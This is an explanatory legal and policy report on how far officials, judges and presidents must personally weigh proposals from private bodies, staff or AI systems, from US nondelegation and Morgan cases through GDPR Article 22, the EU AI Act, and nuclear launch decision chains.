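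The appeals court that the justices reversed had considered how the FCC used its powers as well as what those powers were. In 2024 the full Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found little sign that the FCC had ever made a substantive change to USAC's projections, and treated this as evidence that the company was really setting the charge. That evidence is weaker than it looks. The FCC might have left the projections alone because it never checked them, because it checked them and found them correct, or because USAC knew what the FCC would accept and proposed nothing else. To tell which, a judge would have to investigate how carefully officials did their work each quarter, and the majority's rule avoids that.

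Gorsuch's dissent focused on the power Congress had given the FCC itself. On his view, the scheme would have been unlawful however closely the FCC supervised USAC. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that private nondelegation should be a separate doctrine, because she found no general ban on private delegation in the Constitution's text.

### The horseracing cases

Since *Consumers' Research*, federal appeals courts have disagreed about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation with much wider powers than USAC's. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put the Authority in charge of rules on doping and track safety in thoroughbred racing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, oversees it.

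Originally the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the act. When the Authority proposed rules on horseshoes and some people objected, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's policy choices. The Fifth Circuit struck down this arrangement in 2022, although no rule could take effect without the FTC's approval. Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, which satisfied the judges. The horse owners and trainers who had sued complained that the Authority still wrote every rule. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, answered that "The problem was never that the private entity proposed the rules" but that the FTC could not overrule them.

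Duncan and his two colleagues still held the Authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional. The Authority decides whether to investigate someone, demand records, search a stable or impose a fine, and it hires another private organisation to do much of this work. It can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop breaking the rules, without involving the FTC. By June 2026 its website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

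A person whom the Authority punishes may appeal to an administrative law judge, who hears cases for the FTC, and then to the FTC itself. Both can reconsider the case from scratch. Duncan called this "tail-end" review because it comes after the investigation, the search and the punishment. A fine takes effect at once unless the judge or the FTC suspends it. In one case, private investigators served notice of an alleged doping violation at a woman's home. By her account, they also questioned her coercively and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. She later settled, so the official review ended without a ruling.

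Duncan compares the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts with radar guns stop speeding drivers and issue tickets, which the police and the mayor can later cancel. He argues that anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

The Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky, reached the opposite conclusion in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for the court that any sanction the Authority imposes is open to official review. The FTC could also use its power over the rules to supervise the Authority more closely, for instance by requiring it to ask permission before it brings a case. Because the challengers had attacked the act as a whole, they had to show that it could never operate lawfully.

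The two courts therefore disagree about whether an agency's unused power can count as control. Duncan denies that the FTC has the power in this case, because the act gives the investigations and lawsuits to the Authority and an agency cannot rewrite a statute. He adds that a rule against unreasonable searches would still leave a private body conducting the searches. He also contrasts the FTC with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a private regulator of stockbrokers. That commission can investigate and sue on its own, remove the private body's directors, or take away its role.

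Duncan has the stronger argument about who decides. The Sixth Circuit is right that the FTC can reverse a sanction, but nobody can reverse a search, and people who settle never reach the FTC. His position also fits *Consumers' Research* better than the lenient language about rubber-stamping might suggest. The Court didn't mind how freely an agency approves private proposals, but it did assume that a proposal has no effect until the agency approves it. Fines that apply immediately do not meet that condition.

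The Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict. It kept an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling on hold in October 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court allows national horse racing safety rules to stay in effect* (2024), and in June 2025 it told the appeals courts to reconsider their decisions in light of *Consumers' Research*. The challengers lost in the Sixth Circuit in December 2025 and asked the Supreme Court for review in May 2026. The State of Oklahoma's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) challenges both the rulemaking and the enforcement powers. The Fifth Circuit issued a conflicting decision in June 2026, which the federal government is asking the justices to overturn. The petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them.

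### Work that contractors may not do

Different rules apply when the government hires companies. A 1998 statute describes an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, forbids agencies to contract out such functions. The long-standing text of its subpart 7.5 lists about twenty examples, including conducting criminal investigations, commanding troops, determining foreign policy, deciding what a regulation will contain, choosing whom the government hires and awarding government contracts.

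Policy Letter 11-01 (2011), from the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy, sets out a test for functions that are not on the list. If the work commits the government to one course of action where others were possible, federal employees must do it unless existing policies limit the contractor to a specified range of acceptable decisions and agency officials approve or regularly oversee those decisions. A company running a call centre could therefore waive a late fee under a manual that sets out when to do so, with agency staff checking its work, but it could not decide whether the agency should charge late fees.

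The range in this test resembles the intelligible principle that Congress must give an agency, but the test is stricter because it also requires continuing supervision.

These rules mostly reserve the decision itself for officials. Under the acquisition regulation, gathering information and offering advice or recommendations are not normally inherently governmental. Contractors may even help develop regulations and prepare budgets, though the government treats this work as close to inherently governmental and expects agencies to watch it more carefully. In a few cases, the regulation reserves the drafting too. Contractors may not draft an agency's testimony to Congress or its replies to congressional letters, presumably because members of Congress want to hear from the officials who answer to them.

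Unlike the court cases, Policy Letter 11-01 bars agencies from using a contractor whose involvement is so extensive, or whose product is so close to final, that it effectively pre-empts the officials' decision. This applies even if officials formally approve the work. Under the letter, agencies must also keep enough capable employees to oversee contractors and stay in control of their own missions.

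In 2002 the US Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to plan and manage the replacement of its ships and aircraft, including equipment that the two companies would build themselves. One project lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. Some Coast Guard engineers doubted the design, but the service had given much of the technical responsibility to the contractor and went ahead. The hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight boats in 2006. The next year it took back management of the programme. It had kept the right to approve the work throughout, but had not kept enough people who could successfully challenge the contractor.

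The contracting rules also have a weakness, because agencies mostly police themselves. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the acquisition regulation to keep only the provisions that statutes require or that sound purchasing needs, and officials began to issue replacement text in parts. The basic definition doesn't depend on the rewrite, because Congress enacted it.

### Three tests of approval

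Three tests of approval come from the case law and the contracting rules: whether an official formally approved the proposal, had the power to change it, and could judge it independently. Courts have not settled how the private nondelegation doctrine applies to software. A program is not a private person, although the company that built it usually is. It is also unclear whether an agency that buys a program to do a job has contracted out the job or just bought a tool. But an agency could apply the three tests to AI without waiting for a court to require it.

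Suppose an environmental agency uses an AI system to read inspection reports and draft penalty notices. Each notice names a violation, sets a fine and gives a page of reasons. An official signs 120 of them in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each.

Formal approval requires that a notice have no legal effect until the official signs it. The agency passes this test, and under *Consumers' Research* it would not matter how readily the official signs. The test is weak but useful, because an inspector can check it and the public knows whose decision it was. It also excludes some systems that an agency might want to buy. A program that fined companies immediately and let them appeal to a person would fail, for the reason Duncan gives in the horseracing case. A program that sent each notice unless the official objected within a day would also fail any demanding version of the test,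 though the FCC's rules on USAC's projections allow something very similar.

The coal commission had the power to alter proposals, which the FTC at first lacked. This power matters because an official who can only accept or reject a draft may approve one she disagrees with. For example, the official may think that a factory deserves a fine of $10,000 when the AI has drafted one of $18,000. If she rejects the draft, the factory pays nothing. She would rather fine it $8,000 too much than $10,000 too little, so she signs. She would sign any figure below $20,000 for the same reason. In the 1970s, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described this effect in a study of officials who put spending proposals to voters. The person who writes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal can move the result a long way from what the approver wants. This can happen even if an AI system has no motive. If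 its training has left it with a tendency towards high fines, most of that tendency will carry through to the fines the official approves.

If she can edit the figure, she can solve the problem by changing it to $10,000. But in practice, the power to edit depends on how long editing takes. If the reasons must match the fine and rewriting them takes half an hour, an official with four minutes per notice can only approve or reject it. The same happens if the agency requires a written explanation for each departure from the draft but none for agreeing with it.

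The power to alter also fails when the official cannot tell that something is wrong. Suppose the factory reported its own leak, which normally halves the fine, and the AI left this out. The draft is consistent, and nothing in it suggests that a fact is missing. To find the omission, she needs the inspection report, the time to read it, and enough experience to know that self-reporting matters. She must also be free to reject a draft without damaging her career. Together, these conditions give her the capacity to judge independently, which *Consumers' Research* does not require. The contracting rules come closest to requiring it, because they warn about work so complete that it pre-empts the decision, and a penalty notice that is ready to sign fits that description well.

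The harder a proposal is to check, the more capacity the approver needs. FCC staff can redo USAC's division in a minute and compare its cost estimates with what the programmes spent. This makes "just doing arithmetic" a better reason to accept the arrangement than the Court's remark about how freely the agency approves. Checking a penalty notice properly means reading the inspection report and weighing the violation, which is most of the work of writing the notice. Checking an AI-drafted regulation would also take most of the work of writing one. An approver who spends far less time on such work than an author would need is mostly trusting the author.

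An agency can measure that trust. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies could plant flawed proposals among real ones to test their human approvers, and a regulator could do the same with its drafts. It could also have the official write some notices from the inspection report before she sees the AI's version, which would keep her in practice and show how often her notices differ from the AI's. If she wrote one notice in twenty, or six a day, at half an hour each, they would take three hours and leave about two and a half minutes for each of the others. To keep even the original four minutes, the agency would have to issue fewer notices or hire more officials, and give up part of the saving that led it to buy the software.

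## Officials who decide from summaries, files and scores

An official who signs a proposal often knows the case only through what others have written about it. In the 1930s, during a long dispute over the cost of selling cattle, American judges had to consider whether the person who decides must also have weighed the evidence.

### The Morgan cases

In 1930 the US Department of Agriculture began investigating what commission agents charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. A statute let the secretary of agriculture cap these charges after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, and an acting secretary heard the lawyers' closing arguments. In June 1933 Henry Wallace, who had become secretary three months earlier, signed an order lowering the charges. The agents sued, alleging that Wallace had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from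 talking to his staff.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes held in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that the order was void if this was true. His rule was "The one who decides must hear." Assistants could make inquiries, an examiner could take evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the officer who made the findings had to "consider and appraise the evidence" behind them. Courts treated a secretary's findings of fact as final, which made sense only if he had reached them by thinking about the evidence. Wallace stated in the order that he had carefully considered the entire record. Hughes refused to accept this as proof, because officials could then meet the requirement "by mere assertion".

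The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether Wallace could have handed the whole job to an assistant. If he could, the assistant would also have had to make the order, because the rule did not allow one person to weigh the evidence and another to decide.

The case went back for trial, and Wallace testified. The record ran to about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, and he said he had "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He had read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home, discussed 180 proposed findings with the officials who wrote them, changed a few rates and signed the order. When asked whether the order was his own conclusion, he said it represented his "own independent reactions to the findings" of his staff.

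In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938), Hughes assumed that Wallace had understood the evidence well enough, and said that courts should not "probe the mental processes of the Secretary" if he had given a proper hearing. He struck the order down because the officials who wrote the findings had also conducted the government's case against the agents, who first saw the findings when the order arrived. Hughes compared this to a judge who lets one side's lawyer draft the judgment and never shows it to the other side. When the government asked for a rehearing, the justices gave a somewhat different reason, that Wallace had not made the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence, as the 1936 rule required.

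Wallace held new proceedings and in 1939 set the same rates for the years in dispute. By then more than half a million dollars in disputed charges had accumulated in court. The agents questioned him again at trial about how he had studied the record, whom he had consulted, and why he had disregarded an official's memorandum in their favor. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rates, and Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Wallace "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that nobody may question a judge about how he reached a verdict, and that administrators deserve the same respect.

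### How the 1941 ruling weakened the 1936 rule

The duty to consider the evidence survived, but people who suspected a breach lost the most direct way to prove it, which was to question the official. A court can still read an official's reasons and check whether the evidence supports them. However, staff can write good reasons for an official who has read nothing. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed judges to question officials who had left no formal findings. If findings exist, the challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior before officials can be questioned.

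This standard is hard to meet. In 1973 a new head of the Food and Drug Administration issued long and disputed rules on vitamins within two weeks of taking office. Manufacturers argued that he could not have considered the record in that time. A federal appeals court refused to let them question him because he could properly rely on staff summaries. The refusal is sensible, because if every losing party could cross-examine the official, agency heads would spend much of their time in court and would soon learn to testify that they had read everything.

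Judges can enforce the rule more easily when they can identify a breach without knowing what officials were thinking. In *KFC National Management Corp v. National Labor Relations Board* (1974), the company asked a three-member panel of the board to review a ruling. Two of the members were absent, and their staff assistants voted in their place. The appeals court refused to enforce the resulting order.

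The 1938 ruling also works without any inquiry into the official's mind. If the people affected can see the staff's findings before the decision, they can point out omissions, and they have every reason to look for them. Congress wrote similar protections into the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In formal hearings, parties can object to a recommended decision before it becomes final, and officials who prosecute a case may not help to decide it. An agency could likewise send an AI system's summary to both sides before deciding. The parties could then catch omissions they know about, such as a payment that a claimant remembers making. This would not help people who cannot afford a lawyer or do not understand the file. Outside formal hearings, American law also often lets agencies keep staff summaries private.

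Some of the strain came from how much work the statutes gave to one person. *Procedures in Department of Agriculture* (1940) reported that everything the department did had to go through the secretary or one of his two deputies, except matters the law allowed him to redelegate. In the same year Congress let the secretary delegate regulatory decisions to subordinates, but kept the principle that whoever decides must hear the case. A named officer with time to read the files now decides most such appeals in the secretary's place.

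### The minister who never saw the file

British law, by contrast, normally lets officials exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, and the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. In 1942 an assistant secretary at the Ministry of Works wrote to a food company called Carltona that the government was taking over its factory. The power belonged to the Commissioners of Works, in practice the minister, and the company argued that he had never considered the matter himself. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), Lord Greene replied that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". According to *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, he also limited courts to checking that the decision fell within the power and that officials had acted in good faith.

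In legal theory, the official's act in such a case is the minister's act, so nothing is delegated. The minister has therefore legally decided thousands of matters without hearing of them.

Exceptions exist where Parliament has clearly reserved a decision for the minister in person. Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, was interned without trial in Northern Ireland in 1973 and twice tried to escape. Decades later he learned of a government lawyer's opinion that his detention might have been unlawful because the secretary of state had not considered it personally. The legislation let junior ministers sign a detention order, but the power to make one arose only where it "appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed his convictions for the escape attempts. UKSC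 Blog's *Case Comment R v Adams (Northern Ireland) 2020 UKSC 19* explains that the legislation treated making the order and signing it as separate steps, and reserved only the making for the secretary of state. Most reservations instead require an official's signature and assume that the official has made the judgment.

Lord Kerr, who wrote the judgment, considered the structure of the legislation, its language and the gravity of the consequences. He rejected an earlier judge's view that gravity was irrelevant. Workload also matters. In an earlier case, judges let junior ministers set the minimum terms of life prisoners, partly because 274 such cases needed consideration in 1990 alone. Kerr found no evidence of such a burden in Adams's case, since Merlyn Rees, who became secretary of state in March 1974, had considered every detention order himself. Daly (2020), in *Escape from Carltona?*,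 considers the judgment consistent with the older cases and doubts it will have far-reaching consequences. Parliament passed an act in 2023 to make such orders valid retrospectively, but a Belfast judge found in 2024 that this breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

The principle also depends on having a minister who can answer for the officials. After Northern Ireland's government collapsed in 2017, civil servants approved a large waste incinerator. Judiciary NI's *Court of Appeal concludes that Department did not have power to act* reports that the judges found the approval unlawful. A decision that important would normally have gone to the ministers as a group, but none were in office.

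It is unsettled whether software can act as the minister in the way a civil servant does. In 1998 Parliament expressly allowed a computer to make the minister's social security decisions if an official is responsible for operating it, which would hardly have been necessary if *Carltona* already covered computers. The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a provision. The tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter saying that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. Two of three judges sided with the office, holding that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The requirement of a human mental process therefore protected the agency and left the man who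 had relied on its letter worse off.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

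The word "solely" could let a company avoid the rule by adding an employee who clicks "approve". The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities thus require both the power to alter a proposal, which was decisive in the US coal and horseracing cases, and a duty of consideration much like Hughes's.

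Judges have sometimes enforced the requirement that human review be meaningful. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the software's findings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court put the burden on Uber to show that the review had substance, so it did not have to ask what the reviewers had been thinking. American courts, by contrast, presume that agency officials have properly done their duty.

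### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

In late 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed a larger gap. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and weights as a trade secret. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22. SCHUFA argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made those decisions.

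The Court disagreed, in case C-634/21, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, of 7 December 2023. It took the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Software alone produced the score, so this was satisfied.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases, so the score itself affected the woman significantly.

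Scoring is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court also reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would undermine the rule's purpose, because the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. The lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

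This moves the legal decision to an earlier step. In the hospital example, this would be like treating the ranking of wards by cost as the decision to close one, because directors nearly always closed the ward at the top of the list. The rule applies even if the lender's employee has full authority to lend.

But the Court did not define "draws strongly". If loan decisions usually match the score, loan officers may be following it blindly, or the score may be accurate and they may be reaching the same answer from the applicant's payslips and bank statements. Cases where the score and the documents conflict are more informative. For example, an applicant may have a poor score because the agency wrongly recorded a debt, and her documents may prove the mistake. Banks know whether they lend to such applicants, but SCHUFA usually does not. The same score could be a decision at one bank and only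 an input at another, and the agency has to comply with the law without knowing which.

It is also unclear how far the Court's reasoning applies beyond scores that one company sells to another. An official who receives a ranked list from her own agency's software draws on it in a similar way, but the gap that concerned the Court is smaller there because the same agency controls both the software and the decision. The Court also did not consider text summaries, which can influence a reader just as strongly as a score but give no number to follow or ignore.

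Two weeks later Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a public agency. The Austrian employment service had planned to use software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which would affect the support they received. Counsellors would make the final assignment. The judges held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision, which answers the question of scope for Austria. They sent the case back to a lower court to determine how far the counsellors' choices would depend on the calculation, which is the more difficult question.

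In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an account of the procedure and principles the firm had applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. An applicant who learns that her old address lowered her score can contest it, so the ruling gives people some of the protection against credit scores that the 1938 *Morgan* ruling gave them against staff findings.

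### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. It would keep the three exceptions but widen the one for contracts, so that a company could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the text before it becomes law. The proposal keeps the word "solely" and does not define "decision", so the reasoning in *SCHUFA* could still apply, though companies would less often need to escape it if they could rely on the wider exception.

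The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as notice and human intervention on request, and keeps a stricter rule mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Under this definition, an employee's click alone does not count as meaningful involvement, but regulators and courts must decide how much more is needed.

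### What the AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used in credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and the courts. These duties do not apply yet. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's recommendations, which researchers have measured in experiments.

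Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither sets a minimum time per case or a limit on how many outputs one person may handle. A provider can comply by supplying a well-designed screen and a good manual, even if the agency that bought the system gives each caseworker four minutes per file. The Act comes closest to reserving a decision for humans in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

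The Act also exempts some software from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. Examples in the recitals include indexing, searching and translating files. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. Sorting a file can influence a decision a great deal, as the credit score shows, and the provider first judges whether its own product does. Software that finds the "relevant" pages in an asylum file would be a difficult case because, even if it does not assess the applicant, the caseworker may never open the other pages.

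### Judging reserved for people

Several countries have reserved the work of judges for humans more firmly than that of officials or companies. France's first data protection law, passed in 1978, said that administrative and private decisions assessing someone's behavior could not be based only on automated profiling. For court decisions of this kind, the law left out "only", so a judge could not rely on such a profile even as one consideration among several.

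When Italian courts use AI, Article 15 of the country's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, always reserves for the judge "every decision on the interpretation and application of the law", as well as decisions on the assessment of facts and evidence and on the orders a court makes. Article 14, which covers public administration, is looser. It allows AI "in an instrumental and supporting role", and the person who decides remains solely responsible. Italy's highest administrative court had already set a somewhat more demanding standard in 2019, after an algorithm sent teachers to posts far from home for reasons nobody could explain. It required a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision.

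The clause on facts and evidence covers more than most reservations do, because it also applies to the sorting that comes before the choice. Its limits are hard to see. A program that summarises forty witness statements and gives one of them a single line has done some of the weighing, though no one, including the judge, would call that a decision on the evidence.

Spain's Royal Decree-law 6/2023 defines "assisted action" as one in which the justice system's software generates a full or partial draft of a document that may support a ruling. Under Article 57, such a draft is never a ruling "without validation by the competent authority". The software may produce one only when the user wants it, and the user must be able to modify it "freely and entirely". The judge validates the final text under her own responsibility. These rules give a judge more protection than the official with the penalty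 notices had, particularly because a judge who has not asked for a draft can read the file without one. A court administration could take that protection away without breaking the rule if it assigned cases on the assumption that judges always ask for a draft.

Colombia's Constitutional Court held in ruling T-323 of 2024 that AI must not replace a judge in reasoning or deciding. The Court was reviewing a January 2023 judgment in which a labour judge in Cartagena ordered an autistic child's insurer to cover the costs of his therapy and transport. The judge had put several questions to ChatGPT, including whether the law exempted such a child from fees, and reproduced its answers in the judgment. The Court found no breach of the family's right to due process, because the judge had already reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. It listed the "non-substitution of human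 rationality" among the principles that courts must follow, and told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which followed in December 2024.

It is more practical to ask whether the judge decided before consulting the machine than to ask how much the machine helped, because a judge who decides first cannot have taken the decision from it. But this test still depends on the judge's own account of the order, and most people who use such tools want help before they have made up their minds.

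Nobody can cross-examine a judge about this, as Frankfurter pointed out, so breaches tend to surface through mistakes in the text. In July 2025 two federal judges in the United States withdrew orders after lawyers found errors, including quotations that did not exist. The judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern in Judge Julien Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and that a clerk to Judge Henry Wingate had used the AI search tool Perplexity to pull together information from the case file. Both judges said that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The lawyers caught the errors because they knew the cases and the drafts contained invented material. A draft with accurate quotations but a one-sided choice of facts would have been much harder to catch.

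## Human control of nuclear weapons decisions

A US president facing a nuclear attack might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, whereas Henry Wallace had months to study the Kansas City stockyard rates. The president would also know about the attack only through reports from other people and their machines. Many governments have nevertheless promised that humans will keep making the decisions about nuclear weapons.

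In the United States, the decision to use nuclear weapons is reserved for the president alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The president may take advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers have to follow only legal orders, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal.

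Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the official name for the sensors, links and procedures that support the president. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes two basic requirements, that NC3 always let a president's launch order through and that it never allow a launch without one.

### From sensor to launch order

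A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. If the president wants to retaliate before the missiles land, all five steps of the decision have to fit into this time:

1. Gathering information: infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missiles in mid-flight.
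2. Sorting it: a warning system combines the data, and officers judge whether an attack is under way. They do this in a series of conferences, which move from assessing the warning to preparing a response.
3. Framing the options: military leaders describe the attack to the president, and the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, explains the possible responses. Most are war plans prepared in advance. A military aide carries them in a briefcase, the "football", and the president can ask for a new option if there is time.
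4. Choosing: the president picks an option or decides to wait.
5. Carrying out: the president proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit". The Pentagon and Strategic Command send encrypted orders, and the crews check that these are authentic before they launch.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes the command-and-control expert Bruce Blair, who estimated that the war room would carry out a launch order in a minute or so. Land-based missiles would fire within two minutes and submarines within 15. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

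Some analysts estimate that the other steps in responding to a missile attack leave the president under ten minutes to decide whether to launch. This deadline comes partly from policy. Cold War planners wanted the president to be able to launch before Soviet warheads destroyed American missiles and command posts. But submarines would probably survive an attack, and bombers could take off early, so the president could wait. Critics want to remove the option of a prompt launch, because a president without it would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president is free to wait anyway, and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

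Most of the formal checks on human behaviour apply to the fifth step. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists several: two people must independently confirm and carry out critical actions, no one person has all the information needed to arm a weapon, and electronic locks keep most weapons unusable without a code. These measures protect against a rogue officer or a thief, but not against a president who orders a launch because of a false warning. The crews check whether an order is genuine, not whether there was a good reason for it.

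### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The screens were showing data from a simulation that had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The officers ended the alarm within minutes, before the warning conference moved to the next stage.

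Early on 3 June 1980, displays at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber force showed incoming missiles. The number kept changing, and the displays disagreed. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers again checked with the people watching the sensors, who had seen nothing. A 46-cent computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD. These messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

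On 26 September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a new satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Ground radars showed nothing, but any missiles would still have been below their horizon. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite the incident in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* as an example of the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested systems.

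In the two American cases the sensors were working, and the error arose in the computers that processed or passed on their data, so people could catch it by checking the sensor data directly. Petrov had no such check, because the sensors themselves were wrong and no other source could yet contradict them. He could rely only on his expectations about how a war would start. That is weak protection, because a colleague with different expectations might have reported an attack.

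The officers who stopped these alarms worked on the first two steps and did not have the authority to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They prevented a mistaken decision by ensuring that no leader had to decide. A rule that reserves only the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans would let a government replace all of these officers with software.

### Why warning needs two kinds of sensor

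American warning officers follow a principle called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes this as using two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites. Two satellites of the same design might both mistake a sunlit cloud for a rocket, but a radar would not. Radar is prone to other errors. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computer reported a missile attack. An infrared satellite looking for rocket exhaust would have detected nothing.

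The two sources must also remain separate long enough for someone to compare them. Checking only the final display would not have caught the errors of 1979 and 1980, however many types of sensor fed into it. Hays similarly argues that software that merges sensor data must filter out decoys, natural phenomena and hacked signals but still preserve the separate indications from each source. If an AI system gives officers a single probability of attack, they may be unable to tell when the radar and satellite data conflict.

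Applying the principle takes time, because radars detect a missile later than satellites do. It is also becoming harder to apply, because the United States is adding many cheaper satellites to the few it has certified for nuclear warning. Certification is a rigorous process intended to ensure that a system performs exactly as planned, and Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from uncertified satellites. He also thinks AI might help by making the warning clearer sooner, which would let more people spend longer discussing the response.

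### What governments have promised

Since 2022, most of the nuclear-armed states have made some commitment to human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects these commitments, which are worded similarly but cover different steps. In the table, "information" means the first three steps, when AI could select, summarise or rank what the president sees.

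| Statement | Main wording | Does it cover the information? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where an action is "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
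| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Only if warning and analysis software counts as a weapons system |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
| United States, report to the 2026 treaty conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, but perhaps only weakly |
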